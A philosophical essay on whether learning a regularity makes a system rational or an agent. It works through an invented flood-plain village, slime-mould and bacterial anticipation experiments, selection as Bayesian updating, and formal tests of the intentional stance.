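# Whether Learning a Regularity Makes a System Rational

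## The question, the flood example and three meanings of rational

People call beliefs, choices and actions rational, and sometimes also whoever holds or makes them. To call something rational is to say that it meets some norm, as Melis and Monsó put it in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (2023), but people disagree about which norm. Many philosophers have reserved the word for creatures that can weigh reasons for a belief or an action. Economists use it for consistent choice, and biologists for behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, counts rationality among the most central and least well-defined concepts of cognitive science.

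This looseness starts to matter when we consider learning. Many systems change with experience and do better afterwards, including some that hardly anyone would say can think. Is that enough to make them rational? If so, does that kind of rationality make a system an agent, meaning something that acts rather than something in which events merely happen?

### A village on a river

The test case is an invented village on the flood plain of a river that rises every year, within the same few weeks after the thaw. In the early years the water gets into the houses, drowns animals and spoils the grain stored on the ground floor. Forty years later, a flood of the same height does far less damage. The floors are now raised on posts, and on a fixed date, about ten days before the river usually rises, the households cart their grain up to sheds on a ridge. The villagers also have a taboo against building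 below a certain row of willows, and children learn it along with the village's other prohibitions. Nobody needs to have planned any of this. One family raised its floor after a bad year, the neighbours copied it, and eventually the carpenter built every house that way.

The yearly rise is a regularity, a pattern in the environment that repeats reliably enough for past cases to predict later ones. The village has learned it, if learning means a lasting change in a system that is caused by exposure to a regularity and makes the system's later behaviour fit that regularity. *The roots of rationality*, a survey of adaptive decision-making across several disciplines by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, also defines learning broadly, as "the structured updating of a system's properties from experience". However, it treats learning as something that happens in individuals, and classes changes in a population's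 customs separately, as cultural evolution.

### The argument in four premises

It is tempting to say that the village has become rational about its river, and that something which handles its affairs so well must be an agent. Written out, the thought has four premises:

1. Past floods changed the community's behaviour so that it fares better in later ones.
2. Such a change is the processing of information about the environment.
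3. A system that processes information so as to do better is rational.
4. A rational system is an agent.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes, and it would be false if losses had fallen for some other reason, such as a dam upstream that lowered the floods or new wealth that let the villagers build in brick. The premise is harder to judge if losses fell because the families who built low gave up and left. The mix of households would then have changed without any household changing its ways, and one would have to decide whether that counts as a change in the community's behaviour. An opponent of premise 1 has to show that the losses would have fallen as far without the new practices, or that the practices would have come without the floods. The premise is stipulated for the invented village, but evidence is needed to establish what real flood-prone communities do.

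A counterexample to premise 2 would be a system that past events have permanently changed, that copes better with later events because of the change, and that plainly processes no information. The river may be one. Each flood cuts the bed a little deeper, and a deeper bed carries the next flood with less spill. A defender of premise 2 can say that the riverbed does process information, but then the phrase applies very easily. Otherwise, the defender has to say what the village has that the riverbed lacks.

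A counterexample to premise 3 would be a system that takes in information, does better as a result, and still is not rational. Melis and Monsó offer several in their discussion of economic rationality, on which behaviour is rational if it is the most effective available way to fulfil a goal. They point out that this only requires something to take in and process information and then produce efficient behaviour, given the goal. That is very nearly premise 3, and by that test one could call the workings of a digestive system rational. An addict would also be rational for getting as much of the drug as possible. Allowing only survival and reproduction as goals would rule out the addict, but plants would count as rational.

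A defender could accept that the plant is rational. Melis and Monsó call the biological notion of rationality perfectly respectable for some theoretical purposes, but they object that it cannot capture what philosophers were arguing about when they asked whether only humans are rational. So the examples count against premise 3 only if "rational" means more than that a system does well, and premise 4 seems to need it to mean more.

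Refuting premise 4 requires an example of something rational that does not act. The date for moving the grain is a weak example because, although people would ordinarily call it rational and it does nothing, a date is not a system. A better case comes from explaining a single event at different levels. When a person catches a ball, as Melis and Monsó describe it, the explanation has to include where she sees the ball and that she wants to catch it. Each small adjustment of her arm has a complete physiological explanation that includes no wants. The adjustments are efficient and depend on information, yet her arm is not a second agent. A critic of premise 4 could argue something similar about the village, except that there the agents are the parts rather than the whole. The villagers act, and the pattern of their actions over forty years is efficient, but there is no further agent.

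### Success, coherence and reasons

How premises 3 and 4 fare depends on what "rational" means in them, and there are three meanings to choose from.

By the success standard, behaviour is rational when it serves the system's goal or fitness in its actual environment. What produces the behaviour matters only through its results. Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, defend what they call a consequentialist account of rationality in cognition, in which thought is likewise evaluated by its results.

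By the coherence standard, a system is rational when its beliefs, choices and changes of belief fit together according to stated rules. Philosophers call the version that concerns mental states structural rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this means getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. Each attitude may be harmless on its own, but the combination is incoherent. Some theorists have thought that rationality requires only coherence, a view that *Inquiry under bounds* calls the Standard Picture. The rules might require logically consistent beliefs, degrees of belief that obey the probability calculus, and preferences that satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for consistent choice under uncertainty.

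Under the reasons standard, a system is rational when it believes or acts because of considerations that support doing so. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people who call belief in astrology irrational usually mean that the evidence is strongly against it. They need not think that the believer contradicts herself. Kiesewetter writes in *Review of Fitting Things Together* that the coherence view and the reasons view are the two that have dominated recent philosophical writing on rationality.

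The three meanings require different information to apply. To judge success, one needs to know what the river did, how the villagers behaved and what they lost, but not what anyone believed. To judge coherence, one needs only the villagers' beliefs and intentions, whether or not there is a river. To judge whether they responded to reasons, one has to know what evidence they had and what actually moved them, which is much harder to find out.

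### A village that moves on the right date because of a myth

Now suppose the villagers cart their grain uphill on the right date, but do it because they believe in a river spirit. They think the spirit comes down from the mountains on the feast of the storks and takes any food it finds on low ground. Nobody connects the feast with the thaw.

The village is rational by the success standard because its grain stays dry. By this standard, the story's falsehood matters only if it leads to worse results, and Bhui and colleagues note that erroneous beliefs can sometimes improve performance. Fear of the spirit might well keep people to the date better than a calendar would, because nobody is tempted to wait another three days.

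The village probably passes the coherence standard as well, because the villagers want to keep their grain, believe that the spirit will take it unless they move it, and so intend to move it. Whether the grain stays dry is irrelevant to this standard. The villagers would still pass if the feast fell two months too late and the grain rotted every year, and they would fail, even with dry grain, if they also believed that the spirit can never leave the water.

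At first sight, the village fails the reasons standard, because nothing the villagers have seen supports the existence of a spirit that steals food. Their belief is in the same position as astrology. But they have also seen, or heard from their parents, that grain left on low ground after the feast is gone by the end of the month, which is excellent evidence for moving it. If they move the grain because of this evidence, and the spirit is only a story they have added, then they are responding to a good reason but explaining it badly. A child who trusts elders with a long record of being right about the river arguably has some reason to believe even the story. One way to test what guides the village would be to see whether the villagers changed the date if the river rose three weeks early several years running. If they kept to the feast and went on losing grain, it would be hard to argue that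 they had been following the evidence about floods.

A village can also act on good reasons and still fail. A second village watches the river closely, does everything that its evidence supports, and loses all its grain when a landslip upstream sends down a wave in midsummer. John Broome devised a well-known philosophical case of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Lois eats fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she does not know about it, and it seems wrong to call her irrational. Defenders of the reasons standard mostly reply that a reason counts only if a person's evidence makes it available to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a related demand that the economist Herbert Simon made in 1955, for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity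 that organisms actually have.

Philosophers disagree about whether coherence and responsiveness to reasons are two separate kinds of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome and others use "rational" only for coherence, some hold that the two are ultimately the same, and some try to explain incoherence as a sure sign that at least one of a person's attitudes lacks support. This disagreement makes little difference to the case of the myth village, because a philosopher who reserves "rational" for coherence can still agree that the evidence does not support a belief in the spirit. That philosopher would just not call the belief irrational for that reason.

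### Kacelnik's distinction

The zoologist Alex Kacelnik sorted the meanings by discipline in a 2006 chapter of *Rational Animals?*, and Bhui and colleagues summarise his scheme. PP-rationality, the sense that philosophers and psychologists use, concerns whether the reasoning behind a decision is appropriate. E-rationality, the economists' sense, concerns whether choices are consistent. If choices satisfy certain axioms, one can represent them as maximising a stable preference ordering, whatever process produced them. B-rationality, the biologists' sense, concerns whether behaviour maximises fitness.

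The scheme matches the three standards only roughly. B-rationality is the success standard with fitness as the goal. E-rationality is the part of the coherence standard that deals with choices. PP-rationality includes both the reasons standard and coherence among a person's thoughts, since philosophers care about both. Bateson (2010) remarks that even in the study of animals, people have applied "rationality" to both the mechanisms of choice and their outcomes.

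Animal behaviour gives good reason to distinguish consistency from fitness. Kacelnik and two colleagues argued that obeying the economists' axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a reply to them, recounts one of their examples. Some animals occasionally try an option that yields less energy in the short term, which lets them check whether their surroundings have changed. Their choices then look intransitive, as if they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, though the behaviour is adaptive. A household that stores one sack on low ground every few years, to see whether the river still reaches that far, would look similarly inconsistent.

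Starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further away, roughly as they should to maximise their net energy gain. Melis and Monsó cite this as a standard example of economic rationality in animals. But in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, Huneman and Martens (2017) list starlings, along with hummingbirds, honeybees and amoebas, among the species in which researchers have seen violations of the rules of rational choice.

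### Irrational and arational

Bhui and colleagues call something irrational if it could have met the criteria of rationality but did not, and arational if the criteria do not apply to it. A villager who expects the flood tomorrow, wants to save her grain, and has a cart and an empty shed is irrational if she stays in bed, whereas the river that floods her store is arational.

This is a problem for premise 4. The villager in bed is as much an agent as her neighbour with the loaded cart, so being an agent cannot depend on meeting the standard. At most it depends on being the kind of thing the standard applies to. Falling losses are therefore odd evidence for agency. They are a sign that the village does well, but the question is whether it could be at fault for doing badly. *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) sets a similar condition for animals: a reason is the animal's own only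 if the animal can make a mistake.

The argument also needs "rational" to mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4. Under the success standard, premise 3 is true almost by definition, but nothing obvious supports premise 4, as the digestive system and the plant show. Under the reasons standard, premise 4 looks fairly safe, because whatever acts for reasons presumably acts, but premise 3 lacks support. The coherence standard supports neither premise, because a system can do better while its choices break the axioms, and choices that obey the axioms may come from any process. To infer agency from learning, one would have to show that the village's success comes from responding to reasons, or defend an account of agency that requires less than that.

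Comparing the village with four simpler systems helps to classify it. Past floods shape a riverbed so that it carries later floods better, but the riverbed is clearly arational. A thermostat switches the heating on and off as the temperature changes, though people dispute whether this makes it any kind of agent. A slime mould moves towards food without a brain or nerve cells. A rat in a laboratory cage presses a lever that delivers food. It might press because it expects the food and wants it, or merely because pressing has produced food there before, and an observer cannot tell which from a single press.

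## What learning a regularity consists in

A village that moves its grain on the right date is well suited to its river, but things can come to suit their surroundings in at least four ways. A flood can leave a physical trace, as when it cuts the riverbed deeper. A device can follow a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. Floods can destroy badly built houses and leave the others standing, which improves the average house without changing any individual house. Something that lasts through many floods can also change its behavior because of them. Most people would call only this last case "learning".

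In *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?*, Melkikh quotes Herbert Simon's definition of learning, which covers "any change in a system" that helps it solve a task better the next time. Melkikh objects that opening the system up and rebuilding it would then count as learning. The objection no longer applies if the change must come from the system's own exposure to a regularity. If an engineer raises every floor in a village that floods, the village is improved but hasn't learned, because the change came from the engineer. A riverbed deepened by floods still meets the requirement, because the floods themselves caused the change.

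For each case, it helps to ask whether some state of the system carries information about the regularity, whether the system uses that state to guide its behaviour, and whether the state would change if the regularity stopped.

### Why carrying information is cheap

The usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

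X is what one wants to know, Y is the state that might reveal it, and p(x, y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y. The sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero, and Y gives no information about X. Otherwise the sum is positive.

Suppose half the rivers in a region flood severely every year and the other half barely flood, and that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second have deep beds. Someone who knows nothing about a particular river needs one bit of information to know which group it belongs to, and measuring the depth of its bed provides 0.53 bits on average.

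The riverbed carries information about the regularity, but so do the mud line on a barn wall, the lean of the willows and the number of drowned sheep. Anything the floods affect will differ at least slightly depending on whether they come, which is all the formula requires. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the flood carries exactly as much information about the mud as the mud does about the flood. Mutual information therefore gives very little support to the claim that a system that copes better after past events must have been processing information.

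The thermostat does not count as learning a regularity, but for a different reason. In an old model, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip's shape carries information about the present temperature, and the heating depends on it. But nothing in the device carries information about a regularity, such as nights being colder than days, and it would follow the same rule if they stopped being colder. A thermostat would have learned something if it recorded a drop every evening at six, began to heat at half past five, and stopped doing so after some weeks of warm evenings.

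The riverbed is harder to exclude. Its depth affects where the water goes, but no separate process takes the depth as an input and acts differently depending on it. In the village, the date is separate from what people do about it, and a household could use the same date to move its animals or put off a wedding. One could reply that the flowing water is the process that uses the depth. Asking what would happen if the floods stopped doesn't exclude the riverbed either, because the river would drop its silt and the bed would fill up. The remaining difference seems to be that nothing goes wrong for a river when it spills. Learning makes behaviour fit a regularity, and it is hard to say what a misfit would be for a river. That answer appeals to what is good or bad for a system, which is not part of the formula.

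Simple behavioural tests have a similar weakness. In habituation, a repeated stimulus produces a smaller and smaller response. *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* (2026), which deals with a chemical system, gives this law for it:

Rₙ = R∞ + (R₁ − R∞) e^(−(n−1)/nₐ)

Rₙ is the response to the nth presentation, R∞ is the level where it settles, and nₐ sets how many presentations that takes. A river that spills less with each flood might follow the same curve. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) cites studies of systems ranging from zebrafish larvae and single cells to memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

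### A slime mould that slows down on time

*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, is a single giant cell that crawls at about a centimetre an hour. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa, Tero and colleagues let pieces of it crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air and measured the position of the front tip every ten minutes. They then made the air cooler and drier in three ten-minute pulses at a constant interval. The slime moulds slowed down each time. After the third pulse the air stayed warm and humid, but many of them slowed down again when a fourth pulse would have come.

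Average speed across 43 runs dropped significantly at the first moment when a pulse was due, compared with 39 controls without the regular pulses. Individual slime moulds were less reliable. With an interval of 60 minutes, 30% slowed down at one due time, 20% at two and 10% at three, while 40% never did. The team counted a slowdown only if the lowest speed fell exactly on the due time, so these figures may leave out slowdowns that came a little early or late.

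The experimenters tried intervals from 30 to 90 minutes and found anticipatory slowing at all of them. The slime moulds kept to whatever interval the experimenters had chosen, unlike a struck bell, which always goes on vibrating at its own pitch. Saigusa and colleagues also point out that cycles of this length are uncommon in nature. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have supplied the particular interval in advance.

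After a few missed pulses, the slime moulds stopped slowing in anticipation. When the experimenters gave one more pulse, seven to ten hours into the run, between 33% and 63% of the moulds slowed again about an hour later. A single pulse has no interval, so the hour-long interval must have come from inside the cell. The effect appeared even when the new pulse fell halfway between the beats of the old rhythm. But it appeared only after training with 60-minute intervals, not 40 or 80, so Saigusa and colleagues leave open whether the organism can really recall.

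They explain this with a model in which the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different natural periods. Normally these run out of step, and their effects on the cell's speed cancel out. Each dry pulse pushes them towards the same phase. Oscillators whose natural period is close to the interval between pulses get the push at about the same point in every cycle, so they fall into step. They then reach that point together when the next pulse is due, and the cell slows down. Because their periods differ slightly, they drift apart after a few cycles and the slowing disappears. But oscillators with identical periods stay in step, and a later pulse can line up the different groups again.

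In this model, a state of the cell carries information about the interval between pulses, and the cell's movement depends on that state. The state also fades when the pulses stop, but perhaps not because pulses are missing. The oscillators have different periods, so they would drift apart even if a missing pulse had no effect on the cell. If a dog has learned to salivate at a bell, an experimenter can distinguish unlearning from forgetting by comparing what happens when the bell rings without food with what happens when it doesn't ring at all. This distinction is hard to test in the slime mould because its only cue is the passage of time, which an experimenter can't withhold.

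The experiment also did not measure the benefit of slowing down early, although dry pulses could seriously damage the smallest specimens. Even so, this is a good case of learning within one lifetime, if a change that persists for some hours counts as "lasting". Saigusa and colleagues compare it with the ancient Egyptians' discovery that the Nile flooded at regular intervals. The comparison seems to overstate what the slime mould can do, since the Egyptians could also notice that a flood was late.

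### Bacteria that prepare for what usually comes next

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, gets warm when it enters a mouth and loses its oxygen later, further down. *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos 2008) tested whether the bacterium responds to warmth as a sign that oxygen is about to run out. When the temperature rose from 25°C to 37°C, the cells turned down genes they need to use oxygen, although oxygen was still plentiful. Across the genome, the response to losing oxygen had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to warming, compared with −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for osmotic stress.

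Cell chemistry does not force the two responses to occur together. Tagkopoulos bred bacteria in a reversed environment, where oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did. Within a hundred generations, they grew more than 50% faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the two responses was 0.19 in the new strain and 0.53 in the parental strain. Tagkopoulos concedes, however, that the link could have come from some unknown feature of the bacterium's natural surroundings other than the passage into the gut.

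The paper calls this "a true associative learning paradigm". A criterion from *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* helps to judge that description. A system shows associative change if

p(Y | a, Hₐᵦ) ≠ p(Y | a, Hₐ)

where Y is the response to stimulus a, Hₐᵦ is a history in which a was repeatedly paired with another stimulus b, and Hₐ is a history without the pairing. The criterion leaves open whose history counts. The ordinary bacteria turned down their oxygen genes on warming without first going through any training in which warmth came before a loss of oxygen, so nothing suggests that a cell's own past made the difference. The past of its lineage clearly did. This is evolved anticipation, and the experiment gives no sign that any cell learned the association during its life.

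Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, studied lactose and maltose, two sugars that *E. coli* meets in that order as it moves through the gut. Lactose switched on the genes for digesting maltose to roughly a third of their full level, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes. Cells that had spent three hours with lactose then grew slightly better on maltose than cells that had not. The reverse order gave no advantage, and neither galactose nor sucrose could replace lactose. Mitchell and his co-authors published the result in a journal article, *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009). *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in organisms, notes that they did not directly measure how much faster the maltose enzymes appeared.

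Mitchell also examined three bacterial lines that had grown for 500 generations on lactose without maltose following it. In all three, lactose activated the maltose genes much less than before, although the bacteria could still live on maltose. Mitchell compares this to Pavlov's dogs, which stopped salivating at the bell once food no longer followed it, but he attributes the dogs' response to learning and the bacteria's to evolution. His adviser, Yitzhak Pilpel, says in Weizmann USA's *Exploring the Physical World* that "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar."

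The result is similar for someone who watches a lineage for months. A single ordinary bacterium, living where maltose never follows lactose, has no evident way to drop the useless response. Bhui and colleagues distinguish adaptation as a process from adaptation as a product. Here, each cell has the product, but the process took place in its ancestors. *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments* similarly separates genetic adaptation to long-term change, for which it cites the work of Tagkopoulos and Mitchell as evidence, from faster, epigenetic adaptation, in which gene activity changes but the genes do not.

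Evolution does not always produce anticipation, even where it looks useful. Mitchell spent three months exposing *E. coli* to maltose and then to a heat shock, and the bacteria became more resistant to heat but did not come to treat maltose as a warning. In another experiment, yeast evolved to anticipate a toxin when caffeine was the cue. The Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (2017) reports that this took as few as 50 generations.

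Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) ran a broader test in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*. They used the locations of seven nutrients in the gut to predict which genes *E. coli* should switch on in advance, and 67% of these predictions matched the measured gene activity. The match was 83% for nutrients with similar distributions along the gut, where responding to present conditions would be enough. One failed prediction was that galactose, which comes early in the gut, would switch on the genes for maltose, which comes late. Galactose actually switches them off, and mutants that Rai and colleagues produced with the predicted link were 12% to 20% less fit than the ordinary strain.

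Their explanation is that preparing early harms the bacteria more than it helps them. This is plausible, and they did measure the harm. But they supplied the maltose either with the galactose or an hour later, while Mitchell estimated that the gap between lactose and maltose in the gut was about three hours. Without measurements of harm, the hypothesis would be nearly impossible to refute, because one could always explain a lack of anticipation by saying that it would not have benefited the bacteria.

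A gene network could in principle learn within the life of one cell, because the cell's protein levels can hold a trace of past events while its genes stay the same. *Engineering Basal Cognition* proposes circuits of this kind for *E. coli*. Some would produce habituation or its opposite, sensitisation, and others the massed–spaced effect, in which spaced-out training leaves a longer memory than the same training all at once. The paper also cites recent evidence of this effect in single human cells, and several earlier proposals for genetic circuits capable of conditioning. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) cites another study that applied associative conditioning to models of gene regulatory networks. Models and designs can show what a gene network could do, but they are weaker evidence of what living cells do than the slime mould runs are.

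### When selection looks like Bayesian updating

If a lineage of bacteria can come to anticipate maltose even though no single bacterium learns to, a village might become suited to its river in the same way. Suppose a village has 1,000 houses, 100 of them on posts. In each flood, a house on posts survives with probability 0.9 and any other house with probability 0.5. Nobody rebuilds, copies a neighbour or thinks about the river.

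After one flood, about 90 raised houses and 450 low ones are left, 540 in all, so the raised share has gone from 10% to 16.7%. In general, a type's survivors, counted as a fraction of all the original houses, are its old share times its survival rate. All survivors together, counted in the same way, make up the average survival rate. Dividing the one by the other gives the type's share among the houses still standing:

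new share = old share × survival rate ÷ average survival rate

For the raised houses this is 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.54 = 0.167. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. Shares correspond to probabilities, and survival rates to likelihoods. Each flood multiplies the ratio of raised to low houses by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, with these results (expected numbers, rounded):

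| Floods so far | Raised houses | Low houses | Raised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 450 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 81 | 225 | 26.5% |
| 3 | 73 | 113 | 39.3% |
| 4 | 66 | 56 | 53.8% |
| 5 | 59 | 28 | 67.7% |

After five floods, about 68% of the remaining houses are raised, and the next flood will destroy 23% of the houses, down from 46% in the first. But no household has learned anything, and there are fewer raised houses than at the start.

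The match with Bayes' rule is exact, but the probabilities are about whether a house is raised. Someone who picks a house at random from the original list, and hears only that it survived the first flood, should think it 16.7% likely to be raised. The raised share is not the probability of any hypothesis about how often the river floods.

The distribution of grain among farming families can follow the evidence about a river's floods even if no family changes how it sows. Suppose the high fields yield only in flood years and the low fields only in dry ones. One family always sows 80% of its seed on the high fields, another always sows 40% there, and each sows the rest on the low fields and replants everything it harvests. If they start with equal amounts, the first family will have two thirds of the grain after one flood year. A Bayesian who began by giving equal probability to "floods come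 in 80% of years" and "floods come in 40% of years" would also give the first hypothesis a probability of two thirds after one flood.

The share of raised houses also adjusts poorly when the regularity stops. Without floods both types survive equally well, so the share stays at 68% indefinitely unless posts have some disadvantage. If storms destroyed 5% of the raised houses each year and none of the low ones, the share would take nearly 60 years to get back to 10%. Mitchell likewise takes his bacteria's loss of the response to lactose as a sign that making unneeded maltose enzymes put them at a disadvantage.

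If the population of houses counts as one system, it arguably meets the definition of learning, because floods have lastingly changed its make-up and it now loses a smaller fraction of its houses. But nothing uses the share of houses with raised floors. Whether a house survives depends on its own floor, whatever that share is. By contrast, the wiring that selection has left in the bacterium affects what the cell does when lactose arrives.

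In a 2016 paper, *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution can learn. Selection makes good variants more common, but their case also rests on its ability to alter the connections among genes, much as a learning rule alters the connections in a neural network. Those connections influence which new variants arise, so past conditions affect later variation. The village would have something comparable if its carpenter habitually built a stronger frame whenever he raised a floor, so that even his experiments were passable flood houses. The houses in the table have no such link between floor and frame.

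Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* gives reasons to be cautious about inferring agency from this. Okasha thinks biologists can sensibly treat an evolved organism as if it had a goal, provided its traits work together towards a single end. He is much warier of treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. By the single-end condition, a bacterium is a better candidate for agency than the process that shaped it. The stock of houses is a poor candidate because its features do not work together in this way, and low houses do not collapse for the good of the village.

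In real villages, both selection and changes in what households do will affect the share of raised houses, and the share formula can help separate the two. If the share went from 10% to 30% in a year with one flood, survival would account for 6.7 percentage points of the rise. The other 13.3 would have to come from households that put their houses on posts or from newcomers who built high. Some of those households may have drawn a conclusion from the flood, while others may only have copied the house next door. A researcher would have to look at households whose neighbours had built badly to tell which had happened.

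## Behaving as if rational

To predict what the village will do next spring, we may not need to know whether its households reasoned, copied their neighbours or were simply the ones that survived. It may be enough to assume that the village wants dry grain, knows roughly when the river rises, and will act accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his description of it as interpreting a person, animal or artefact by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. The paper contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics.

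For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well, and we don't first have to find a belief inside it. His view gives a lot of weight to as-if rationality, which is behaviour that we can describe as pursuing a goal in light of beliefs, whatever produces it. If he is right, the village may have beliefs about the river in much the same sense as a villager does.

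### What the stance predicts that a list of customs does not

An anthropologist could list the village's customs. In an ordinary year, this list is the better guide to what the village will do, because it includes the exact date for moving the grain, while assuming that the village wants dry grain only narrows the date to a week or two.

Predictions based on the list and the goal start to differ when something new happens. If a merchant buys the whole harvest in winter, someone relying on the list would expect the households to take their carts up the hill empty, while someone relying on the goal would expect them to stay at home. If a mason builds a watertight granary beside the river, the goal gives a reason to expect the villagers to use it, but the list doesn't. The anthropologist could add an entry to the list for each case, but only after seeing what the villagers did.

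So the intentional stance is useful here to the extent that the villagers keep their grain dry in situations their customs don't cover. If they drag even empty carts uphill, the list of customs is the better description. Forty years of floods in the same few weeks provide almost no evidence either way, because both descriptions predict much the same behavior every spring.

Brian Gaines of the University of Calgary, who modelled how agents come to credit one another with knowledge, also justifies such descriptions by their usefulness. He is willing to view a society as a single adaptive agent, made up of organisations, groups and individuals that resemble the whole. But he warns that it is a further assumption that an agent exists behind the behaviour, and that people also make this assumption because it is useful, not because anyone has proved it. The village could therefore qualify for the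 intentional stance even if the villagers were the only agents.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by stating how it responds to each input, or as an agent by stating the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, only reacts to the position, but a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short.

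If agent and device are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the device descriptions.

Suppose the anthropologist's list gives a probability of 0.9 to carting on the fixed date and 0.1 to carting earlier. The goal of dry grain gives the same probabilities in a normal year, but gives 0.9 to carting earlier when the snow melts early. The two descriptions therefore do equally well in normal years. Each time the villagers cart early in a year of early snowmelt, the ratio of A to D grows ninefold. After three such years the ratio is 729 to 1, and the probability that the village is an agent is 99.9%.

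Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they allowed were to reach one of the balloons. The devices could react only to the triangle's last move and to whatever was in the cell in front of it. The figures below are negative logarithms of A and D, so the description with the lower figure fits better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
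|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the agent descriptions made the moves about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The method also classified the inefficient path as an agent's, so it does not require perfect rationality. But when agents were not allowed to switch goals, the agent figure for the path that changes direction was 92.14, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

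The choice of devices matters just as much. "Cart the grain when the water turns brown" is a purely reactive rule, and it might predict the early years as well as the goal does. Orseau and colleagues also consider admitting every rule that a computer could follow, with more weight on shorter programs. But one of those programs is a general-purpose planner that can be given any goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the planner's fixed length to the description. They suggest penalizing devices for computing time to restore the difference. Since agents' planning would not be penalized, however, nearly everything might then look like an agent, and they propose compensating with a heavier penalty on long goals. That may work in practice, but the idea of agency doesn't determine how heavy the penalty should be.

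### Reading beliefs off internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which one has to choose actions for the sake of rewards without seeing the full state of the world. Their test has two parts. There must be a way of reading each internal state as a set of probabilities about the hidden state of the world, such that every new input changes the probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. The system's output must also be the best action given those probabilities and the goal:

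ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

Here m is the internal state, ψ(m) is the belief one attributes to that state, π\* gives the best action for each belief, and ω(m) is the action the system takes.

Suppose the villagers use a peg in a row of holes to predict whether this year's flood will be early. Each day they move the peg one hole to the right if the water is muddy and one to the left if it is clear. Muddy water is three times as likely before an early flood as before a late one, and clear water is three times as likely before a late flood as before an early one. If the middle hole stands for a probability of 50%, the next holes to the right stand for 75% and 90%, and those to the left for 25% and 10%. Each move then changes the probability exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

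One evening the villagers have to decide whether to cart early. If they do, they lose sowing time worth two sacks of grain. If they wait and the flood is early, they lose ten sacks. Carting early is therefore better when the probability of an early flood is above 20%. If they cart whenever the peg is no more than one hole left of the middle, the village and its peg pass the test, even if nobody there has heard of probability.

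On this reading, they would fail if they moved the peg when the water was muddy but not when it was clear, because if muddy water is evidence for an early flood, clear water must be evidence against one.

They would still pass if muddy water had nothing to do with floods. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not correct, and actions to be best according to the system's own model. This is a formal version of the coherence standard, so a village can pass and still lose all its grain. The test also demands exact Bayesian updating, which is so strict that most people would fail, though Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision and that other notions of agent are possible. It is unclear what the internal state of a village without a peg would be.

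### A goal for every fixed way of behaving

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which beliefs and goals one could consistently attribute to a system based on its outward behaviour. They start from its policy, the rule, written down or not, that maps what the system takes in to what it does. They then look for an environment and a goal for which no other policy would do better. The environment is the one the system supposedly believes it is in, so it can be quite unlike the real one. The goal is for a "success" to happen at least once, and the system may never find out whether it has.

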